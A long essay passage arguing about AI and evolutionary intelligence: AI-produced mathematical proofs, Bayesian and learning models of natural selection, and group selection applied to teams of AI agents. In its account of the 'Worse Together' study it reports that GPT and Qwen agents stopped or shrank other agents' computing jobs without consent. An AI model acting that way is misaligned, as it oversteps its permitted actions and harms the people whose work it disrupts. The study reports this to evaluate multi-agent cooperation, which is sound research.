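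If intelligence means achieving difficult goals, these results are very strong evidence of it. They are less decisive if intelligence is defined by economy of means. De Toffoli and Duede quote the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied heavily on searching enormous numbers of positions. Krakauer and colleagues could accept the comparison and say that brute force has turned out to work in mathematics, as it did in chess.

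The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to support them. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it is correct and proves the right statement. But Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, said that nobody understands it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

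Many mathematicians care about understanding at least as much as correctness. Bessis (2026) begins *The fall of the theorem economy* with William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that AI companies were putting technical validity first. Krakauer and colleagues hold a similar view of intelligence, which they call "a property of understanding and only incidentally a matter of capability".

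But the reasoning may have been less wasteful than the proof's length suggests. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge bets most of it is unnecessary. The proof also contains an analogy of the kind Krakauer and colleagues admire. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov found an elementary argument for a version of the problem about polynomials. It uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same points, which has no obvious counterpart in whole numbers. The new proof builds a substitute from a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end but that he guided the work to the right situation, so the credit for the analogy is at least partly his.

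AI proofs can be readable. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A human-readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, ranked first, and the Riemann proof ranked last.

The counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture is much harder for Krakauer and colleagues to dismiss. When a ball spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. If coordinates can be complex numbers, every linear transformation in a finite number of dimensions above one has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. The conjecture was that this is also true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space for every linear transformation that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed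 factor. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the conjecture, but withdrew it because it had a gap.

Claude proved in a five-page paper that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that on 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier question. OpenAI had built a transformation out of separate blocks, using projections that commute with it, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. Any such projection marks out an invariant subspace, so this design could not solve the harder problem. Claude instead linked copies of a block by small perturbations, and it had a proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and helped improve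 the writing. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that three independent checkers accepted the formal version of the proof and that this version states the problem correctly.

Krakauer and colleagues say that good analogies carry an idea to a new problem through "thoughtful and minimal modification". That description fits what Claude did very well. The result is also short enough for a specialist to read and learn from, unlike the Riemann proof.

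They could still object that a short proof may come from a very long search, since the number of pages doesn't measure how much computation the model used. They could also point out that the idea came from a closely related problem, which is a smaller step than from gravity to electric charge. Finally, a proof is external behaviour, and they want evidence that the network formed and used coarse-grained variables of its own. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence in an explanation, but requiring it as a test of intelligence is too strict, because people called mathematicians intelligent for their proofs long before anyone could look inside a brain.

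The best remaining argument from Krakauer and colleagues is about learning. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently. Evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, while a network starts with random weights, which could make the comparison unfair. But the genome is too small to contain much of what an adult knows, so a baby must mainly inherit an efficient way of learning, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by intelligence.

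In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), Melanie Mitchell still explained why AI doesn't think or reason like humans. The later proofs don't show that it does, but they suggest that "emergent capability at best" underrates systems that can adapt an idea and reach a five-page answer that specialists had failed to find for decades. The efficiency of such systems depends on how much computation and training they need for each new idea, and by that measure people probably still have a large advantage.

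## Is natural selection a kind of learning or intelligence?

Natural selection produced the human brain, including its efficient way of learning. Some people wrongly infer from this that evolution must be intelligent too. A process can lack the properties of what it produces. For example, a printing press can produce physics textbooks without understanding physics. Showing that evolution is intelligent requires evidence about how it works, as well as about the animals it has produced.

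*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) uses a common definition of learning, by which a system learns if it gets better at some task with experience. An organism can hardly change the genes it inherits, so if natural selection is a kind of learning, the learner is the population, a collective whose units are organisms. The modest claim is that selection changes a population the way evidence changes a rational person's beliefs. The bolder claim is that evolution also gets better at producing useful variation.

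### Selection and Bayes' rule

The replicator equation is a simple model of selection in a population with several types of organism:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type i in the population, $f_i$ is its fitness (the average number of offspring), $\bar{f}$ is the mean fitness of the population, and $x_i'$ is the type's share in the next generation. Suppose three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 4. The mean fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9, so the third type's share becomes 0.2 × 4 / 1.9, or 0.42. The first two types' shares become 0.26 and 0.32.

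Bayes' rule specifies how a rational person should change the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose someone draws a ball from one of three bags, without knowing which bag it is. The bags have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 20%, 40% and 80% of their balls are red. If the ball is red, the new probabilities are the same as the new shares of the three types:

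| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share of the type, or old probability of the bag | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fitness of the type | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of a red ball from the bag | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| New share, or new probability | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The results match because fitness has the same role in one equation as the chance of the evidence has in the other, and only the ratios between the three values matter. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, discovered this equivalence independently. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concluded that natural selection is Bayesian inference because any process that includes a Bayesian update counts as inference by definition.

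That definition is too broad. If someone splits their savings 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three investments, which then grow by factors of 1, 2 and 4, the new proportions are also 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. Nobody would say that the savings have inferred anything. Shalizi put the point the other way round, saying that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. Harper likewise treats Bayes' rule as a special case of that equation, because a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are. A harmless insect that looks like a wasp, for example, benefits from the resemblance only while predators mostly meet real wasps. In the usual form of Bayes' rule, the chance of drawing a red ball from a given bag doesn't depend on how probable the other bags are.

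The match also leaves out much of evolution. A type with a share of zero stays at zero whatever its fitness, so the replicator equation cannot produce a new type. The equation omits chance too. If the next generation in the example had only five members, drawn at random according to the new shares, the fittest type would disappear about 7% of the time.

Changing environments cause a different problem. Suppose the fitnesses in the second generation are 4, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 4. Each type's two fitnesses then multiply to 4, and the shares return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This is reasonable for someone who thinks one hypothesis is true throughout, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. But if the environment has really changed, the recent evidence should count for more.

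Adding mutation helps with this. Akyıldız's *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) extended the comparison to populations in which some offspring differ in type from their parents. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes the result as a match with methods for tracking a hidden state over time. A ship's navigator similarly uses each landmark to narrow an estimate of the ship's position, then widens the estimate because the ship keeps moving. Selection corresponds to the narrowing and mutation to the widening. However, a good navigator widens the estimate by as much as the ship could have moved, while nothing guarantees that mutations match the way an environment changes.

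Researchers are still working on the comparison. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses the replicator equation itself to update an agent's probabilities, whereas in earlier models the players in a game did the Bayesian reasoning. In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), Iacovacci rejects the Bayesian view of evolution because of mutation and compares evolution to a series of experiments. A parent is the control, its mutant offspring receives the treatment, and the difference in their fitness is the effect of the mutation.

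Iacovacci also proves that, when fitnesses are constant, the mean fitness of a population changes for two reasons. Selection raises it by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the example this is 1.29 / 1.9, or 0.68, which takes the mean from 1.9 to 2.58. Mutation then adds the average effect of all new mutations, with those in fitter parents counting more. This effect is negative if most mutations are harmful, and if they are common enough, selection can no longer preserve the fittest type.

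This is a better account of where new information comes from, but the proof assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. In a real population, a new mutation starts in a single organism, which may die by accident before its advantage makes any difference. Whether that one organism survives is therefore weak evidence of whether the mutation is useful.

### Learning how to vary

Watson and Szathmáry (2016) went further in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, arguing that learning theory might explain how evolution improves its own ability to evolve. Selection can act only on existing variants, and these depend on development, the process that turns an embryo into an adult. For example, if one gene affects the length of both front legs, a mutation in it can lengthen both at once, whereas if each leg has its own gene, most such mutations lengthen only one leg and make the animal limp. Since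 genes control development, selection can also change which variants tend to appear.

Many genes make proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes. Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypes to remember*, model such a network as follows:

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,p_i(t) + \tau f\Big(\sum_j m_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the amount of gene i's product, δ is the fraction that decays at each step, and τ is the fastest rate at which a gene can make more. The number $m_{ij}$ is positive if gene j stimulates gene i and negative if gene j inhibits it. The function f turns the total input into a number between 0 and 1. The amounts start at the embryo's values and change until they settle, and the final amounts represent the adult. This model is close to Hopfield's network, but interactions between genes replace the weights, and a gradual threshold replaces the sharp one.

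Selection on the interactions can have much the same effect as Hopfield's storage rule. Suppose the environment favours organisms in which genes 1 and 2 are both active. A mutation that makes gene 1 stimulate gene 2 slightly more brings gene 2 closer to its best value, so organisms with this mutation have more offspring. If the environment favours an active gene 1 and an inactive gene 2, selection favours a change in the opposite direction. These changes add up over many generations. If two environments favour matching states for the two genes and a third favours opposite states, the interaction ends up positive but weaker than if all three had favoured matching states. Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, first showed in simulations that gene networks can store several past forms in this way.

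In *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017), Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues asked whether such a network could also produce useful forms that selection had never favoured. Their simulated organisms resembled insects with four body parts, each either present or absent. Four values encoded each part. For the front wings, ++−− meant a pair, −−++ meant none, and the other 14 combinations were mixtures of the two. There were eight complete body plans, not counting mirror images, and the organisms evolved in environments that favoured only three of them, one at a time. To test what the population had learned, the researchers froze the interactions, started development from random embryos and recorded which adults formed.

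The results depended on how often the environment changed. When it changed every two generations, the population evolved a single compromise that combined the most common state of each part and matched none of the three favoured plans. When it changed every four million generations, the population produced only the first plan it had encountered. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the population could produce all three plans and, less often, three new combinations of the same parts. No rate of change produced all eight plans.

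Kouvaris and colleagues compare this failure to overfitting, in which a learning system memorises its examples instead of finding the general pattern. As the simulated populations evolved, they kept getting better at producing the three past plans but eventually got worse at producing the other five. Random noise in the environment only delayed this decline, while a penalty that weakened strong interactions prevented it. With a penalty that pushed every interaction towards zero by the same amount, the population learned to produce all eight plans, although it had evolved with only three.

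Simple arithmetic suggests why this penalty worked so well. Any two values within a body part have the same relation in all three plans, so selection pushes their interaction in the same direction three times, giving it a strength of 3. Values in different parts may have no real connection, but they can't match in exactly half of three plans, so the pushes don't cancel out. If they match in two plans and differ in one, an accidental interaction of 1 remains. Halving both interactions gives 1.5 and 0.5, so the accidental one survives. Subtracting 1.5 from each, stopping at zero, leaves the real one at 1.5 and removes the accidental one.

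*Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, a 2016 World Economic Forum article, describes the ability to learn as "an inevitable product of random variation and selection when acting on connections". Some kind of memory may be hard to avoid, but the simulations show that generalisation is not inevitable. Kouvaris and colleagues had to set the cost carefully, because the population memorised its past when the cost was too low and learned nothing when it was too high.

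Szilágyi and colleagues tested the memory in a more realistic setting. Earlier work had followed a single lineage that kept any improvement, but they simulated a population of 100 individuals with 100 genes each. The embryos also had to develop into the right adults for three environments. The interactions between genes started at zero, and selection gave them, on average, the same pattern of positive and negative signs as a rule the researchers had worked out by hand.

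In networks built by that rule, every 100 extra genes made room for only about two to six more forms, compared with almost 14 patterns per 100 units in a Hopfield network. Szilágyi and colleagues warn that this comparison is rough. Their networks had the harder task of reaching the right adult from the right embryo, and the two figures are based on different definitions of capacity.

Evidence from living organisms is more limited. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* cites several species of *Pheidole* ants that don't normally produce "supersoldiers", very large workers with huge heads. Researchers induced them to produce supersoldiers in the laboratory, which suggests that the ants had kept the developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years without using it. Similarly, some mutant birds grow crocodile-like teeth. These cases show that old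 forms can return, but not that the ants or birds store them as a Hopfield network stores patterns. A few old genes may have survived because they have other uses.

Adaptation may not always need selection. Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) argue in *Evolution by natural induction* that a network can adapt if its connections give way slightly under stress and something occasionally disturbs it. *Evolutionary Connectionism* gives the example of particles joined by springs that weaken when stretched. The springs gradually adjust to the positions in which the system spends most time, which makes it more likely to return to them. If this counts as learning, then learning is very common and is poor evidence of intelligence.

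### What selection can find in a reasonable time

Simulations show what happens in particular cases, but computer scientists can also prove general limits on what can evolve. In *Evolvability* (2006; journal version 2009), Valiant asks which responses a population could evolve without an enormous number of organisms or generations.

In Valiant's model, an organism meets n conditions, each present or absent, and either responds or doesn't. Each combination of conditions has a best response. The organism gains a point when it chooses the best response and loses one when it doesn't, so its average score lies between −1 and 1. In each generation, the population can test only a limited number of mutations, each on a limited number of experiences. Selection keeps a mutation that improves the score by a measurable amount. If there isn't one, it keeps a mutation that makes little difference. A class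 of responses is evolvable if a population can get close to a perfect score from any starting point with resources that grow only moderately with n. For 100 conditions, resources that grow as n² would reach 10,000, which Valiant considers feasible, but resources that grow as 2ⁿ would exceed 10³⁰.

Suppose the best rule is to respond only when both A and B are present, and all combinations of conditions are equally common. An organism that responds to an irrelevant condition C is right half the time and scores 0. A mutation that replaces C with A raises the score to 0.5, because the organism now errs only when A is present without B. Adding B raises it to 1. Each step improves the score noticeably, and Valiant proved that populations can evolve any rule that requires a certain set of conditions to be present.

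Parity rules are different. A parity rule is to respond when an odd number of conditions from some set are present. For a set of two conditions, A and B, this means responding when exactly one is present, which is the XOR operation. If the organism uses the wrong set, even one that differs from the right set by a single condition, it scores exactly 0. No wrong set is better than any other, so selection can't move gradually toward the right one. With two conditions it is easy to find the right set by luck, but with 100 there are more than 10³⁰ sets to try. Valiant proved that encoding the rules differently wouldn't help.

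A computer that can examine individual examples does not have this difficulty, because it can find the right set by solving a system of equations. Valiant also proved that a computer can learn from examples everything that is evolvable in his sense. Evolution in this model is therefore a restricted kind of learning, because it uses only each variant's overall score, without using information about which experiences caused the variant's mistakes.

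The proofs for both kinds of rule assume that all combinations of conditions are equally common, which is unlikely in nature. The model also has a fixed best response, whereas predators, prey and parasites keep changing one another's environment. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) described the theory as "largely untested empirically" and ran simulations of six classes of rules, including parity. Simulations can show how the model behaves at realistic sizes, but they can't establish that living cells face problems of this kind.

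### Foresight, valleys and models

The most common objection to calling evolution intelligent is that selection has no foresight. A trait's usefulness a thousand generations from now cannot make it spread today. Evolution therefore seems unable to prepare populations for environments they haven't encountered.

Kouvaris and colleagues reply that learning systems cannot see the future either. A child who has learned to add can solve a new sum because it has the same structure as the old ones. In the simulations, the interactions inside each body part spread because they were useful at the time, and they remained useful because later environments favoured new combinations of the same parts. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution can never prepare for anything new. But it works only if the future shares the relevant structure with the past, and *Evolutionary Connectionism* accepts that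 a benefit that hasn't happened yet cannot be the reason for a connection. A person, by contrast, can prepare for an unfamiliar danger as soon as they are told about it.

A related objection is that selection works against crossing valleys, where changes are harmful at first and useful only later. Suppose two mutations each reduce fitness by 10% on their own but increase it by 20% together. In a large population where most organisms have neither mutation, the share with only one falls by about 10% each generation, and after 20 generations it is 12% of its original size. Someone who knew about the later benefit would accept the temporary loss, but selection acts against it. A small population may cross the valley by chance, but the later benefit doesn't make this more likely.

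Learning how to vary can help a population avoid some valleys. If earlier selection has linked two traits so that they change together, one mutation can change both and the population never has to enter the valley. Watson, Mills and colleagues describe computer models in which variables that often occur together become linked and then change as a group. These models solve problems that similar models without such groups cannot. Linking traits probably helps evolution with valleys between familiar combinations of traits, but it doesn't help when crossing a valley requires a combination unlike any in the past.

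Finally, one could object that evolution has no model of its problem. This is true of the replicator equation, which tracks only each type's share of the population. It is less true of the gene networks, because their evolved interactions record which features have gone together in past environments. The networks also meet some of Krakauer and colleagues' conditions for emergence, since a whole body part comes to act as a single variable that the population can reuse in new combinations.

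Still, evolution cannot use this record to predict the result of a change without trying it. An engineer can calculate that a bridge would collapse and choose another design, while natural selection can reject a bad design only after real organisms have failed to survive or reproduce. This seems the most serious of the three objections to calling evolution intelligent, and it explains much of the force of the other two, because a system that could compare imagined futures could prepare for a new danger or accept a temporary loss.

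In *Intelligent design without a creator?* (The Conversation, 2016), Watson argued that evolution may have been smart to find building blocks that made it easy to evolve something as complicated as the eye, so we shouldn't conclude that evolution is dumb just because small steps were enough. This is reasonable if intelligence means success at many tasks, but Legg and Hutter's definition also requires goals, which a population doesn't obviously have.

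Evolution does much worse if intelligence means learning efficiently. In the simulations of Kouvaris and colleagues that tested the effect of noise and costs, the populations evolved for nine million generations to learn how four body parts vary, something a person could see from a few drawings. The mutations in these simulations were very small, so we can't infer much from this number about the speed of real evolution, but blind trial and error is slow in any case.

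Natural selection is therefore a kind of learning in a fairly strict sense, though it is more like gradient descent than like a trained network. Natural selection and gradient descent both change a system in small steps that improve a score, and neither requires any understanding of the result. If people call either the trained network or the rule that adjusted its weights intelligent, it is usually the network. By the same standard, the intelligence that evolution has produced belongs to the animals rather than to natural selection.

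## Does it matter whether a collective was designed or selected?

Natural selection has shaped brains for more than 500 million years and ant colonies for more than 100 million. Developers can assemble a group of AI agents in an afternoon, from language models trained mainly to help individual people. This difference suggests an objection to the comparison. Brains and colonies work because selection acted on them as wholes. Animals with badly organised brains and colonies with badly organised workers left fewer descendants. Most groups of agents have not gone through similar selection, so there is little reason to expect their members to work well together.

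### Fleet deer and fleet herds

The biologist George Williams drew the distinction behind this objection in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Fast deer are more likely to escape predators, so selection on individual deer makes the whole herd fast. Because this speed did not evolve for the herd's benefit, Williams considered the group a herd of fleet deer rather than a fleet herd. Similarly, earthworms improve their soil, but their digestive systems evolved to feed the worms.

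A group adaptation is a trait that exists because groups with it outreproduced groups without it. Suppose some herds had lookouts, which stopped feeding to watch for wolves, and these herds survived and split into new herds more often than the rest. If that is why herds have lookouts, then having lookouts is a group adaptation. If a trait helps the group but exists for some other reason, the benefit is accidental.

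Many strengths of AI groups are lucky benefits in this sense. Developers train models to write clearly for people, and clear messages also help agents work together. A group of ten excellent agents may do well simply because each of them is excellent. But training on one-on-one conversations with people gives an agent no practice in group skills such as keeping quiet when nine copies of it are about to report the same thing.

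### Selection between and within groups

In 1972, George Price published an equation that separates the two levels at which selection can act. Like the replicator equation, it tracks how common a trait is, but it also takes account of who lives with whom. For groups of equal size, it is:

$$\Delta \bar{p} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W_i,\, p_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_i(w_{ij},\, p_{ij})\big]}{\bar{w}}$$

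Here $p_{ij}$ is 1 if member j of group i has the trait and 0 if not, and $w_{ij}$ is that member's number of offspring. $p_i$ and $W_i$ are the averages of $p_{ij}$ and $w_{ij}$ in group i, and $\bar{w}$ is the average number of offspring in the whole population. The covariance (Cov) is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average over all groups. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

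Suppose there are two groups of ten, with eight helpers in the first and two in the second. Each member has 10 offspring plus 5 times the fraction of helpers in their group, and helping reduces a helper's own offspring by 1. In the first group, helpers have 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 offspring and the others have 14. In the second, helpers have 10 and the others have 11.

Helpers do worse than their neighbours in both groups. Their share falls from 80% to 104/132, or 78.8%, in the first group, and from 20% to 20/108, or 18.5%, in the second. But the first group has more offspring, so the helpers' overall share rises from 50% to 124/240, or 51.7%.

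The equation splits this rise into a part between groups and a part within them. The groups average 13.2 and 10.8 offspring, each 1.2 from the overall average of 12, and their shares of helpers are each 0.3 from the average of 0.5. The covariance between groups is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and dividing by 12 gives +3.0 percentage points. Within each group, the covariance is the effect of helping on a helper's own offspring times the shares of helpers and non-helpers, or −1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. Dividing this by 12 gives −1.3 points.

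The outcome depends heavily on how the same ten helpers are distributed:

| Share of helpers in the two groups | Change due to selection between groups | Change due to selection within groups | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | −2.1 points | −2.1 points |
| 80% and 20% | +3.0 points | −1.3 points | +1.7 points |
| 100% and 0% | +8.3 points | 0 | +8.3 points |

If the groups stay apart, the gain in the middle row will not last, because the first group's share of helpers keeps falling even as it outgrows the second. Helping can keep spreading only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups.

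One can also explain the rise by looking only at individuals. The average helper lives in a group with 68% helpers, and the average non-helper in a group with 32%. Helpers therefore gain 3.4 offspring from help, and non-helpers gain 1.6. The difference of 1.8 is larger than the one offspring a helper gives up by helping. When helpers live together because they are related, biologists call this kin selection. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), treat the two descriptions as exactly equivalent. Philosophers still argue about which one gives the cause. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson held that in such cases selection acts on groups, while Gildenhuys (2003), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, argued that they had misinterpreted their own model.

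Selection between groups is not enough for a group adaptation, as Williams's herd of fleet deer shows. Suppose that one herd of ten has eight fast deer and another has two, that each fast deer has 11 offspring and each slow deer 10, and that no deer affects any other. The share of fast deer across both herds rises by 2.4 percentage points. The equation attributes 0.9 of these points to selection between groups, only because the herd with more fast deer has more offspring.

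### When a group becomes an organism

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the best-known account of how groups turn into individuals in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. In each case, units that once reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Competition between the units threatens every such whole, as when a cancer cell outreproduces its neighbours and kills the body.

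Gardner and Grafen worked out when biologists may treat a group as a superorganism, meaning a group with adaptations of its own. They pictured each group as an agent that picks its traits π from a set of possible traits Π so as to have as many offspring as possible:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} W(\pi)$$

They then looked for six ways this picture should match the mathematics of selection. For example, if all groups do equally well, no gene should become more or less common. If no gene is becoming more or less common and no new mutation could spread, every group should already be doing as well as it can.

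All six hold if the members of each group are clones. Four hold if the members differ genetically but something completely suppresses competition between them, so that every member of a group has the same expected number of offspring. In every other case, none of the six is guaranteed. In the first row of the table above, for example, helpers become rarer even though both groups do equally well.

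Clonal groups do better than groups of suppressed competitors because of how new traits arise. Suppose a new behaviour benefits a group only if every member has it. If the mutation that causes it occurs in the founder of a clonal group, every member inherits it. In a mixed group, the first mutant is alone, so the behaviour does not work and selection does not favour it.

Suppressing competition still makes a large difference. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, ranks it with kin selection as one of the two main forces behind cooperation. He reasons that members who can't compete with their neighbours can gain only by making the group more productive. Honeybee workers suppress competition by removing eggs that other workers have laid. Gardner and Grafen argue that this policing is a cause of group adaptation and so cannot itself be a group adaptation.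 It may have evolved because it served the genetic interests of the individual workers who do it.

Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extended the result to colonies with one breeding queen and sterile workers. All six links hold there too, even if the workers control what the colony does. But selection can act on the workers' genes only if the workers are related to the queen. The links fail if workers also lay eggs or several queens breed. Only some stingless bees and some ants are known to have colonies in which one queen monopolises reproduction.

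This weakens the objection's account of ants. Argentine ants, which reliably find the shorter branch of a bridge, usually live in colonies with many queens, so they do not meet the strict conditions. Gardner and Grafen accept the term superorganism as an approximation where competition inside the group is negligible. Selection on whole colonies probably still explains much of what ants do together, but a colony can evidently be effective without being a perfect superorganism.

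### Are copies of one model like the cells of a body?

Two copies of a language model have the same weights, so they are at least as alike as two cells in a body. They also do not reproduce within their team, so no copy can outbreed the others. In theory, a team of copies meets Gardner and Grafen's conditions better than almost any ant colony.

But meeting these conditions only removes an obstacle to group adaptation. For a team of copies, the Price equation's term for selection within groups is zero, but so is its term for selection between groups unless successful teams somehow produce more teams like themselves. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) suggests treating each running copy as an individual, a model family as a lineage, and a cycle of training and deployment as a generation. Copies that earn money or attention help to pay for more copies. On this account,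 selection favours model families that earn a lot, and favours teamwork only if customers pay for it.

Unlike the cells of a body, copies of a model may also have conflicting goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that someone copying an agent can copy only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Two copies with the same weights but different instructions can have incompatible goals.

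*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this situation. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. When a separate Claude Opus 5 agent ran each researcher's jobs, the agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, even though they could message one another. A single Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank one another's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, although Opus 5 agents never did.

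Knowing that the others are copies does not reliably increase cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a game about contributing to a common pot, and falsely told them that they were playing against themselves. When instructed to prioritise collective welfare, all four contributed less if they thought they were playing themselves than if they thought they were playing "another AI agent". The effect mostly disappeared after the researchers reworded the instructions, so it probably reflects the prompts more than any sense of kinship.

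Even copies with the same goal can hinder one another by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine copies could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups of OpenAI's Sol completed 6.00 on average. Giving all nine copies the same number reduced this to 5.12, while giving each copy a different number raised it to 7.25. The copies requested the main option about equally often in both cases, but the requests were better distributed between groups when the numbers differed. Google's Gemini also did best with different numbers, but Claude Haiku made the same choice in every condition. The cells of an embryo face a similar problem and solve it by responding to different chemical signals in different places.

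*Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the objection directly. The researchers evolved small neural networks, each with 82 weights, to follow chemical trails. Each network was alone during evolution. Every ten generations, the researchers made 1,024 copies of the best network and put them together in an arena where each copy left its own trail.

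In a representative run, the group collected the most around generation 500. Its results then got worse, although a single network still performed just as well alone. Selection never depended on how the networks behaved together, so nothing prevented the decline. These networks are far simpler than language models, but the same thing could happen whenever developers improve a model on solo tasks and then deploy it in groups.

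### When users copy whatever pays

People may also select among AI agents without meaning to, by switching to whatever works well for someone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each of three games, first in words and then as computer code. These fixed programs were the agents that played the games.

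In the public goods game, each player either keeps one point or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players, including those who kept their point. In a group of 4, a contributor gets back 2/4 of a point and so loses half a point. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 2/64 and loses almost the whole point. In both cases, the group as a whole gains one point from the contribution. In the second game, players avert a disaster only if at least half of them contribute, and in the third they can ruin a shared resource by taking too much.

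A population of 512 simulated users played in random groups. Each user then compared their earnings with those of one other user and sometimes copied that user's choice of model and attitude. On a scale from 0 to 1, a user copied someone who had earned 0.2 more with a probability of 55%, and someone who had earned 0.2 less with a probability of 45%. This small difference accumulated over 2,000 rounds of copying. The results below use a scale on which 0% is the worst possible total for the players and 100% the best:

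| Game | Result in groups of 4 | Result in groups of 64 | Collective users in groups of 4 | Collective users in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results of small groups to selection between groups. The Price equation shows why this selection is much weaker in large groups. If half of all users are collective, a random group of 4 has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective users. For a group of 64, the chance is less than 1 in 10¹⁹. More generally, differences between random groups account for 1/4 of all variation when groups have 4 members but only 1/64 when they have 64, so almost all selection in large groups happens within them, where free riders do better.

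The simulation leaves out much that could help. Players could not communicate or recognise one another, and users cared only about earnings. Willis and colleagues also found that the figures depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, although large groups remained riskier. The study is therefore a weak forecast, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that selection makes collectives work. Selection acted throughout and made the large groups worse, because it rewarded individual users.

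### Supplying by design what selection supplied

A designer can give a group many of the features that evolution gave bodies and colonies. In the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, teams did much better with a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent that served everyone. In some versions, only the lead had the tools to modify jobs. This suppresses competition more completely than honeybee policing, because the other agents cannot interfere at all.

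In another environment, agents acted for patients who needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. To fit a patient in, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment and rebook that person. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. After the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The researchers found the problem in one round of analysis, whereas correcting it through natural selection would have taken many generations of failed clinics.

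However, these remedies were specific to each environment, and somebody had to notice the problem first. Selection can preserve a solution that nobody understands, which helps when a group is too complicated for its designer to see what is going wrong.

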